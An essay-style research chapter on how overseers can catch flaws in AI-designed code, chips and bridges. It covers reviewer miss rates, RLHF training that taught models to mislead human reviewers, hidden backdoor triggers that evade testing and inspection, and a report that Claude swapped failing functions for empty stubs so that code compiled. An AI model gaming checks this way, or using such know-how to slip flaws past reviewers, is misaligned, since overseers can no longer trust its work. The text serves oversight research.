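Some unknown flaws are more avoidable than others. In a comment on johnswentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), leogao separates harms that an AI could have foreseen but negligently didn't from harms that would happen even if it tried its hardest to prevent them. If the AI designing the weld had the right table but never checked it, the overseer could tell it to check, but only after thinking of the requirement. Another commenter, Buck, suggested asking the AI whether people would be happy with the outcome of its plan. johnswentworth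 replied that this leaves out effects people would dislike but never notice, and that overseers generally don't know which questions to ask. He may be too pessimistic about ordinary engineering, where codes and past failures suggest many of the questions, but his objection is a good one for designs with no precedent.

Even when a flaw surprises everyone involved, someone else may have known about it. One of the Millennium Bridge's engineers told the trade magazine Building that "no one could have foreseen the problems". But an article he later co-wrote for Ingenia describes film of the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying sideways under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. Few practising bridge engineers had heard of such cases because they had not been widely published. An AI that had learned about these cases in training might have known something the human designers didn't, and the same flaw could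 then fall within informed oversight.

For flaws that neither the AI nor anyone else knows about, DeepMind suggests measures including more capable AI, automatic checks on each action before it takes effect, and deployment in stages. Opening a bridge to small groups before large ones is a sensible precaution against many defects. But the Millennium Bridge gave almost no sign of its problem until the number of people on it reached a critical level, so testing it only with smaller groups would not have been enough.

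## Reading the artifact: how often human reviewers find the flaw

Even a flaw that can be found with enough effort will be missed if nobody makes that effort or looks in the right place. People most often check finished work by reading it and trying it out. Researchers can measure how well this works most easily with code, because they can plant a defect and count how many reviewers notice it.

### Code that passes its checks

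Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave six small programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew at least basic Python. An AI coding agent wrote the code, and participants handed it over once it passed the automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an obvious error that failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

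Participants readily identified the obvious errors but corrected the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. One function had to merge overlapping class times, but the agent's version also merged back-to-back classes, and only 1 participant in 12 corrected this. Another function added up members' bills but ignored refunds, and 9 in 12 corrected that.

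In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they caught the defect, so an overseer's confidence gives almost no warning of a miss. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

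Programming experience helped. Beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Few of the misses happened because participants did no checking of their own. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. But in 23 tasks this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code, and was unlikely to expose the missing refunds. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not have revealed them. Participants could have found the flaw by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero.

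Participants tested a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. An overseer who only has to accept or reject the code doesn't need to repair it, but counting those four cases as successes raises the rate only to 45%.

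Most of the failures therefore happened before the participant had seen anything wrong. This is a mild form of the difficulty Christiano described, in which the overseer could understand the problem but has no reason to think of it. A list of untested requirements would probably help such a reviewer more than an instruction to be careful.

Warnings seemed to help for a while. The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious error, but 1 of 11 when one correct piece of code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the true drop could easily be smaller.

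It is hard to say whether professional reviewers would do better. One participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes, and a team about to ship software to customers might check more. But each task involved one short function with written requirements, while a real codebase has thousands of functions whose requirements are often unwritten.

### Training on what reviewers approve

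The agent in that study had no incentive to hide its defects. Two years earlier, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards a model for winning approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from a second model that has learned to imitate people's ratings.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Reviewers saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. The researchers could mark the verdicts because they had an answer key. For the passages,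 it came from people who judged without a time limit, and for the programs, it came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

After the model was trained, reviewers approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The reviewers' error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the passages, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% when the stand-in was trained on general ratings of chatbot answers. When the stand-in was trained on ratings of the same kind of task, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two answers.

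The most relevant figure for an overseer is how often reviewers approved wrong outputs. After training, this rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the passages with the task-specific ratings, and by 18.3 percentage points on the programs. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase.

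The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed elsewhere. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

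The reward matched the reviewers' verdicts almost as well as one reviewer's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49). A critic could object that such a weak reward was bound to produce bad programs, but a developer who paid for real ten-minute reviews might have trained the model on much the same signal.

The models were small even for 2024, and the time limits were tight. Later work suggests that the time limits were not the only problem. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* chose when to stop and still missed most of the silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Kaufman and colleagues whose title describes programmers as "poor and overconfident judges" of one kind of AI-written code. But the researchers planted the defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, so that study can't show whether training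 on human approval makes current models' mistakes harder to find.

### The footbridge that a second firm had checked

Civil engineers have long had independent firms check designs for flaws that one person might overlook. Such a check did not prevent the collapse of a footbridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami. On 15 March 2018, its 174-foot main span fell onto the road below, killing six people and injuring ten.

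The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), places the failure at a joint near the north end, where a diagonal member and a vertical member met the deck. The diagonal pushed into the joint at an angle, so part of its force tended to slide the joint along the deck. Such a joint is safe only if its resistance to sliding (its capacity) exceeds that force (the load). The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, miscalculated both. Construction Business Owner (2019) reported that the board named these errors as the probable cause and inadequate peer review by a second firm, Louis Berger, as a contributing factor.

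The error, like the bad weld, was of a kind that recalculation can reveal. After the collapse, the Federal Highway Administration modelled the forces at the joints, and the accident report compares its results with FIGG's. In the board's judgement, the peer review missed the error because the review was incomplete and the firm was not qualified to do it. Reviewers who don't recalculate the forces at a joint can't find an error in them, however carefully they read the drawings. An overseer who relies on a second opinion therefore needs to know which calculations the second firm repeated, since its signature alone doesn't show this.

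Cracks near the joint were also evidence of the defect, and two days before the collapse they were three to four inches deep. FIGG's engineer in charge had this evidence but misjudged how serious it was, like the programmers who saw a wrong result and didn't recognise it. The engineer also did not get an independent review of the plan to deal with the cracks. On the day of the collapse, workers were retightening steel rods inside the diagonal member while six lanes of the road below were open.

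This is a single case, and people investigate collapses far more often than they count the errors that peer reviews catch, so it can't show how often such reviews fail.

### Comparing a chip with a trusted layout

Chip reviewers who have a layout they trust can check a manufactured chip without guessing what might be wrong. They photograph the chip and look for differences from the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips made with progressively smaller components. They wanted to catch a factory that secretly alters a chip, and they assumed that the design itself was clean.

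One team arranged for each chip to differ from its design file in ten places. The four chips had about 3.4 million logic cells in total (small standard blocks, such as a single logic gate). In four of the ten places, the chip had an extra cell where the design file had only inactive filler, and in the other six it had a different cell from the one in the file. A second team ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the design file.

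| Manufacturing generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The second team found 37 of the 40 changes, a far higher rate than the programmers achieved. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the chip with the smallest components. The team also had 517 false alarms, many caused by dust or debris. On the 28 nm chip, only 7 of 367 alarms were real, so someone would have to examine about 52 suspicious cells for each real change, which is tedious but feasible. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggests in the Horst Görtz Institute's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that microscopes built for imaging chips, clean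 rooms and machine learning could improve the results.

The method works so well because the software only checks whether the chip matches the design file, which doesn't require analyzing what a circuit does. For the same reason, it can't find a backdoor that an AI put into the design. The factory would reproduce the extra circuit, the photograph would match the layout, and the comparison would show no difference.

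To use this method on an AI's design, the overseer would need another version that they already trusted. They might have one if the AI had only modified an existing chip. They could then check only the changes, as programmers do when they review an edit to an established codebase. A new layout can only be compared with the specification, which describes what the chip should do but not how to arrange its cells. Two very different layouts can both satisfy it, so a difference between them would not be evidence of a flaw.

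### What planted flaws can and cannot show

The coding study and the chip study could both count misses because the researchers knew where the flaws were. Planted flaws also allow a fair comparison between reviewers or methods, since everyone faces the same ones, and they can show the step where a review goes wrong. An organisation can test its own reviewers in the same way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes experiments in which an organisation instructs an AI to sabotage research or insert backdoors and records what percentage of the attempts its oversight catches. As the paper acknowledges, this does not measure whether the AI would attempt sabotage without being told to, and the protected environment needed for safety may make the test less realistic.

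Overseers can use the detection rate for planted defects to estimate how many flaws remain in real work, but the estimate is accurate only to the extent that the real defects are as hard to find as the planted ones, which overseers usually can't check. Suppose reviewers who catch 39% of planted defects also find ten genuine ones in a codebase. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the codebase had about 25 genuine defects, and 15 remain. It had only about 13 if the genuine defects are as easy to find as the ignored refunds, and 120 if they are as hard to find as the wrongly merged classes.

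Test conditions can also make reviewers more alert than usual. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions were faulty, and one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after seeing the first results. A reviewer who sees one serious defect a year has much less reason to stay suspicious.

A more basic limit is that these studies can't measure how often reviewers miss flaws that nobody could recognise, even with unlimited time. Researchers can plant only flaws they know about, and they need a reliable answer key to mark reviewers' verdicts on unplanted flaws, as Wen and colleagues did. These tests can therefore show that a reviewer is unreliable, but a reviewer who finds every planted flaw may still miss a backdoor that a capable AI has designed to survive inspection.

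### When there is too much to read

All these results come from reviewers who gave the work some attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference must be time spent on the repair. At 10.8 minutes each, a reviewer could get through about 44 short functions in an eight-hour day, and an AI agent can write that many in far less time.

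*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* includes data on whether reviewers of open-source AI projects are keeping up with the code submitted. The data cover 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can review each other's changes before they join the codebase. Between early 2024 and the nine months to June 2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

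Making the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code would produce a fall of roughly that size. The fall suggests that reviewers gave each line less attention, but comments are a crude measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a long, repetitive file carefully and have nothing to say about it.

The evidence on whether anyone reviews the changes at all is more mixed. In the same data, human reviewers continued to look at about 80% of changes without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor equally. Reviewers looked least often at changes from accounts that submitted them in bulk, and the rate for those accounts fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

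Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend in the opposite direction. The share of accepted pull requests written by AI agents that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which was also the usual rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' work is independently reviewed more or less often than human work therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such data can't establish why review is changing. A review rate also doesn't measure how many defects the reviewers found.

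*Comprehension Audits* proposes to check the reviewers' understanding directly. Independent auditors choose a piece of an AI developer's research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, perhaps ninety minutes long, in which those people explain the work without an AI's help. For every important aspect of the design, the code and the process, at least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the field can't yet do that. If the team fails, it must pause any release that depends on the work until it understands what it couldn't explain.

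Auditors can discover that understanding has broken down by examining a random sample of the work. If a fraction p of all pieces of work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90. But random audits are a poor way to find one particular flaw. If a single piece of work in a thousand contains a backdoor, 17 audits have a 1.7% chance of even selecting it.

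The evidence for the audits is so far indirect. The proposal cites randomised experiments in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library, and an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading AI company. Auditors may also be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or can deny them access.

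Passing such an audit would also be weaker evidence against some flaws than against others. An engineer can explain every feature of a bridge and still have taken the strength of one weld from the wrong table. Questioning is more likely to reveal the chip's extra circuit, because the team may have no good answer when an auditor asks what it is for. But the auditor first has to find that circuit in a layout with billions of transistors.

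## Testing, simulating and proving: what each can settle

An overseer who can't find a bad circuit by reading the layout can have a machine test the chip on millions of inputs. Testing takes less insight than reading, and it lets the overseer calculate how strongly a clean result suggests that the chip is sound. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how rarely the fault appears and whether someone made it rare on purpose.

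### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose an artifact fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and the overseer tests it on n inputs drawn at random from the same mix. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean run, the overseer can set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

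Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean tests, the overseer can be 95% confident that the artifact fails on at most about 1% of inputs, and after 3,000 clean tests, on at most 0.1%.

The overseer can use this rule without understanding the artifact, but they must be able to recognise a failure, and the tests must resemble the inputs the artifact will receive. The second condition did not hold for Wen and colleagues' programs, because training had fitted them to simple tests and they failed on others.

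Random testing is also unreliable against a backdoor. Suppose a chip misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit value. There are 2⁶⁴ such values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a billion random tests have about a 5 in 10¹¹ chance of including the trigger. If all billion tests pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in a billion. That bound is correct for random inputs, but an attacker who knows the value can enter it on the first try. Testing every value once would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

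Testers can do much better if the artifact reveals partial progress. A *coverage-guided fuzzer* is a program that makes small random changes to inputs and keeps any input that sends the code down a new path. If the code compares the trigger one byte at a time, a correct first byte opens a new path, so the fuzzer keeps that byte and starts on the second. It needs at most 256 tries for each of the eight bytes, or 2,048 in total. The advantage disappears if the path stays the same until all eight bytes are right.

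### The Pentium's missing table entries

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. For example, it gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip worked out each quotient two bits at a time using a table of 1,066 entries, five of which were missing.

Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would go wrong. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A billion would have given them a chance of about 10%. A finished chip could do 27 billion divisions in hours, but engineers want to find such a fault before the factory makes the chip, and simulating a circuit is much slower. At a thousand simulated divisions a second, 27 billion would take about ten months.

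Testers who knew how the divider worked could instead have aimed one division at each of the 1,066 entries, which would have reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 25 million. Constructing divisions that reach the rarest entries takes some mathematics.

Intel calculated that the bug would cause an error for an ordinary spreadsheet user once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, calculated once in 24 days, because it assumed that people did more divisions and used numbers more likely to trigger the bug. A bound from random testing applies only to the mix of inputs that the tester chose, and the maker and the customer may disagree greatly about that mix.

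### Half a million lines in eleven days

Programmers usually write each software test to check a behaviour somebody thought of, often after a bug report, and rarely choose tests at random. A recent rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, gives some idea of how much a very large collection of such tests can establish.

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used copies of Anthropic's Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), up to about 64 copies worked at once, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success, but he also describes its mistakes in detail.

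The port added about a million lines. Sumner read many of them beside the original, and other copies of Claude reviewed every line, but he also relied heavily on Bun's existing tests. These were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 separate checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

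Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, separates two ways a check can go wrong. The check may not run properly on the right artifact, or it may run properly but be unable to distinguish acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. Sumner guarded against the first by confirming himself that the tests were running. He had good reason to, because Claude had earlier replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins when he asked for code that compiled. He stopped this by changing the instructions.

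The second kind of failure did occur. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original program registered a file inside an `assert` statement, which checks that a condition is true. Zig runs the code inside such a statement in every version of the program. The Rust compiler leaves the equivalent statement out of the version that users receive, so the new program no longer registered the file. In another case, Claude had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects used more than that, and a test could reveal the fault only if it did the same.

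The 1.4 million clean checks cover only what Bun's developers thought of testing, and its users do many other things, so the rule of three can't be used to conclude that Bun fails at most about twice in a million uses. The tests had also missed bugs before the port, since the new version fixes 128 that are present in the last Zig release. Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (September 2026) list at least ten further faults that first appeared in version 1.4.0, the first release in Rust, without attributing them to the port or any other cause.

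Still, the tests did show that a program too large for one person to read closely behaved like its predecessor in over a million specific ways. That is strong evidence that the translation was mostly right. A port is unusually easy to test because, unlike a new codebase, it has a predecessor that defines the right answers. But a test for existing behaviour doesn't reveal anything the AI has added, unless the addition interferes with what the test checks. Sumner's team later ran fuzzers on the parts of Bun that read code and data files. The 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, but even that many would be unlikely to find a well-hidden 64-bit trigger.

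### Code that passes but that its maintainers would reject

The overseer may also want things that the tests aren't designed to measure. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past problems from open-source software projects. An automatic grader tests each proposed fix and passes or fails it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. The grader had passed 265 of these fixes.

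The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the maintainers' approval rates by 0.68, so that an AI whose fixes did as well as the human ones would score 100%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The average gap between the grader's pass rate and the maintainers' approval rate was 24 percentage points with the adjustment and 35 without it.

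Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. Others were for fixes that had passed the tests but didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. The maintainers had no automatic tools of their own, and METR asked them not to penalise the AI for leaving out tests.

In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff read some of its changes and found none that the project could have merged as they stood. The tasks were much larger than those in the later study, as the human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17.

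METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their changes after comments. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. But an overseer who accepts whatever passes the tests also gives an AI no chance to revise, so the gap is relevant to that policy.

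Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests accompanying a fix may check for that particular change and reject a correct solution that works differently. This was uncommon in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at fixes the tests had rejected for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one of those problems.

### Recalculating a bridge and parking lorries on it

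A simulation is a test run on a model of the artifact. Bridge engineers depend on simulations because they can't build a thousand bridges and overload each one. An error in the model can mislead everyone who uses it.

In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord while its builders were testing it. Engineers had calculated the forces with a computer model that divides a structure into small pieces. Where certain walls met, the pieces were too large and too distorted, and the model underestimated the shear stress by 47%. A later calculation with a finer model predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it had failed. A competent second team could have found the error if it had built its own model instead of rerunning the first one.

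A second model can share assumptions with the first. If both teams assume that pedestrians push only downwards, both will approve a footbridge that sways sideways under a crowd, as the Millennium Bridge did. If the second team copies the type of each weld from the AI's input file, it will repeat the AI's mistake about fatigue strength, even if it uses different software. An overseer who wants an independent calculation should ask where the second team got its loads, its material strengths and its description of the joints.

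For a load test, engineers park lorries of known weight on the finished bridge and measure how much the deck sags and the steel stretches. They compare these measurements with the model's predictions. The measurements don't depend on the model's assumptions, so the test can reveal missing steel, a support that has sunk or a model that is too stiff. But it wouldn't reveal the bad weld, because the AI calculated the stress at that joint correctly and got only the fatigue strength wrong.

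Design codes give each type of welded joint a category number, which is roughly the range of stress, in megapascals, that it can survive two million times. The number of cycles a joint survives falls roughly with the cube of the stress range. If the AI used category 71 for a joint that belongs in category 36, the joint's actual life is shorter than calculated by a factor of (71/36)³, or about 7.7. A weld designed for 120 years would then last about 16. An afternoon's load test with a few lorries would add only a few of the millions of cycles needed for the weld to fail.

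A laboratory can test the weld by repeatedly stretching and releasing a sample of the joint. At five cycles a second, two million cycles take less than five days, though the laboratory needs to test several samples because identical welds break at different times. The test doesn't depend on the table in which the AI looked up the wrong value, but the overseer has to suspect that type of joint before ordering it.

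### What a proof covers

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover every input. In *formal verification*, someone writes the specification as a mathematical statement and proves that the artifact satisfies it. A program called a *proof checker* confirms each step. The checker is usually far smaller than the system being verified, and it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI found the proof.

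Consider a simple compression routine that replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and a count, so that AAAB becomes A3 B1. The specification might require that compression lose nothing:

for every text s, decode(encode(s)) = s

A short argument can prove this, but no number of tests could, because there are infinitely many texts. The empty text encodes to nothing, which decodes back to nothing, so it satisfies the requirement. Now suppose that some text s satisfies it, and put one more character, c, in front of s. If s already begins with c, the encoder adds one to the first count. Otherwise it adds a new pair, c1, at the front. In both cases decoding gives c followed by s, so the longer text satisfies the requirement too. Since the empty text satisfies it, so do all texts of one character, then all texts of two, and so on.

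The argument assumes that a count can grow without limit. If the program stores each count in a single byte, the highest count is 255, and adding one more takes it back to 0. A run of 256 As then becomes A0, which decodes to nothing. Random tests would practically never find this defect, since the chance that 256 random capital letters are all the same is about one in 10³⁶¹. A careful attempt to prove the real program correct would find it, because the proof would fail at the step that adds one to the count. But a proof about an idealised version would succeed despite the defect.

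Every proof about a real system relies on assumptions, such as that the compiler translates the program correctly or that the chip does what its manual describes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the interface between proved and unproved code.

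There is also good evidence that proofs keep bugs out of the parts they cover. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs to the developers (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). One of the compilers, CompCert, has a proof for its central stages. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which those stages produced wrong code, although every other compiler they tested had bugs of that kind.

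### A true theorem about the wrong thing

An encoder and decoder that both return the text unchanged also satisfy the requirement on the compression routine, because no information is lost. The theorem is true, but this routine doesn't produce the smaller files the client wanted.

No lossless routine can make encode(s) shorter than s for every file s, so adding that requirement wouldn't repair the specification. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so at least two n-bit files would have to share an encoding, and the decoder couldn't tell them apart. A realistic specification might require that no file grow by more than a few bytes. This wouldn't guarantee the savings the client wants, so the overseer would have to measure them by testing the routine on a sample of ordinary files.

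Suppose the overseer has a proof that a chip's multiplier returns a × b for all 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers. Then no secret value can make the product wrong, and no feasible amount of testing could establish that. After the Pentium's division bug, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used a theorem prover to show that the division program of AMD's rival K5 chip gives a correctly rounded answer for every permitted pair of numbers. Their proof assumed that the chip's basic addition and multiplication were correct.

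But the extra circuit that switches off memory protection could be triggered by particular inputs to the multiplier without changing any product, so the theorem about multiplication would still be true. To rule out this backdoor, the overseer needs a different theorem, such as that no sequence of inputs lets one program read another's memory. Even that theorem wouldn't rule out a circuit that reveals the memory's contents through the time the chip takes to respond, unless the specification covers timing.

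### When an AI writes the proof

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) estimated in *seL4* that it took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools, to prove the correctness of an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. AI could greatly reduce this work, and the overseer wouldn't have to trust the AI's reasoning, since the proof checker would reject a bad step.

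For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave AI models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, which works with Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply much more of the proof. Success on an older set of Dafny tasks had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so current models may already do much better than these figures.

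Those models were given the specification. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) also asked models to write specifications from plain-English descriptions of 189 programming tasks in Lean. In the first version of the paper, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51.0%, with one attempt at each. It completed only 3.6% of the proofs. Proof-writing has probably improved most since then, because a checker gives a model immediate and reliable feedback on a proof, whereas no checker can confirm that a specification captures what the client wanted.

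An overseer who receives code, a specification and a proof from the same AI can therefore skip reading the proof but has to read the specification. They also need a list of everything the proof assumes, which tools can produce automatically. Proof languages let an author assume a statement without proving it, which is useful during development, but an author who assumes something false can prove anything. The compression routine's specification is one line, far easier to read than the program. For Bun, someone would first have to write down precisely what a JavaScript toolkit should do.

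### What the impossibility results cover

Several theorems show that some kinds of checking are impossible or infeasible. Each applies only under certain conditions, so they don't show that nobody can verify a complex design, although people sometimes read them that way.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no single method can correctly decide for every program whether its outputs have a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose a method could always tell whether a program ever prints a certain password. Take any program P and build a new one that runs P silently and then prints the password. The new program prints it only if P finishes, so the method could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can do this.

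Rice's theorem rules out a single method that always gives a correct answer for every program. An overseer has a particular program to judge and can refuse it if the checker can't reach a verdict. The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory. A chip has a fixed number of memory cells, so it has a finite number of states. A computer could in principle search them all, though there may be far too many for this to be practical.

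*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, shows how a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a model that learns from data. In one result, nobody who only tries inputs can feasibly find even one on which the model differs from the honest version. Like much of internet security, this result assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures. In another, even someone who sees all the model's parameters and its training data can't feasibly detect the backdoor. That result covers a simple kind of model that uses randomly chosen numbers, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard for computers.

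The second result depends on the model's randomness, because the trainer replaces truly random numbers with others that look just as random. An overseer could prevent this by supplying the random numbers and confirming that the trainer used them. Most choices in a bridge design or a chip layout have an engineering purpose, which an overseer can ask about. The results would matter for a bridge if a trained model controlled its dampers, and they also matter for judging the AI designer itself.

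Paul Christiano returned to the subject with Jacob Hilton and others in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which asks when a defence is possible. In their game, an attacker takes a function and changes its output on a randomly chosen trigger, while leaving it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender sees the changed function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger or an ordinary one. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, not find it in advance.

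The defender can win if the function belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They run the suspect function on many random inputs, which almost certainly miss the trigger, and train a fresh copy on the answers. If the copy and the original disagree on the input the defender has to judge, that suggests the input is the trigger. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that works even though learning such trees appears to be hard.

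They also proved that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The proof assumes a strong form of *obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that two programs with the same size and behaviour become indistinguishable.

| Result | Bridge | Chip | Codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Does not apply to the structure | Does not apply, since memory is finite | Applies to a method that must decide every program |
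| Goldwasser and colleagues | Only to a trained model that controls it | Only to a trained model stored on it | Only to a trained model included in it |
| Christiano and colleagues, no defence for all circuits | Does not apply to the structure | Applies if the design may be any circuit, however scrambled | Applies if the code may be any program, however scrambled |

The last result matters only if the maker may submit a scrambled design, and an overseer can refuse designs that nobody can understand. The overseer then loses some good designs, as Christiano told Wei Dai, but none of these theorems shows that the loss is large for an ordinary bridge, chip or codebase.

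The Rust compiler already imposes a rule of this kind. It accepts ordinary Rust code only if it can establish that the code never uses memory after releasing it, so it rejects some safe programs. Programmers can mark a passage as `unsafe` to lift some of the restrictions. According to Sumner, about 4% of Bun's new code is in such passages, mostly single lines that deal with libraries written in C or C++. During the port, a reviewing copy of Claude caught a bug in which the new code released some memory while one of those libraries still had its address. The code had compiled without an error.

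## Comparing the work with what already exists

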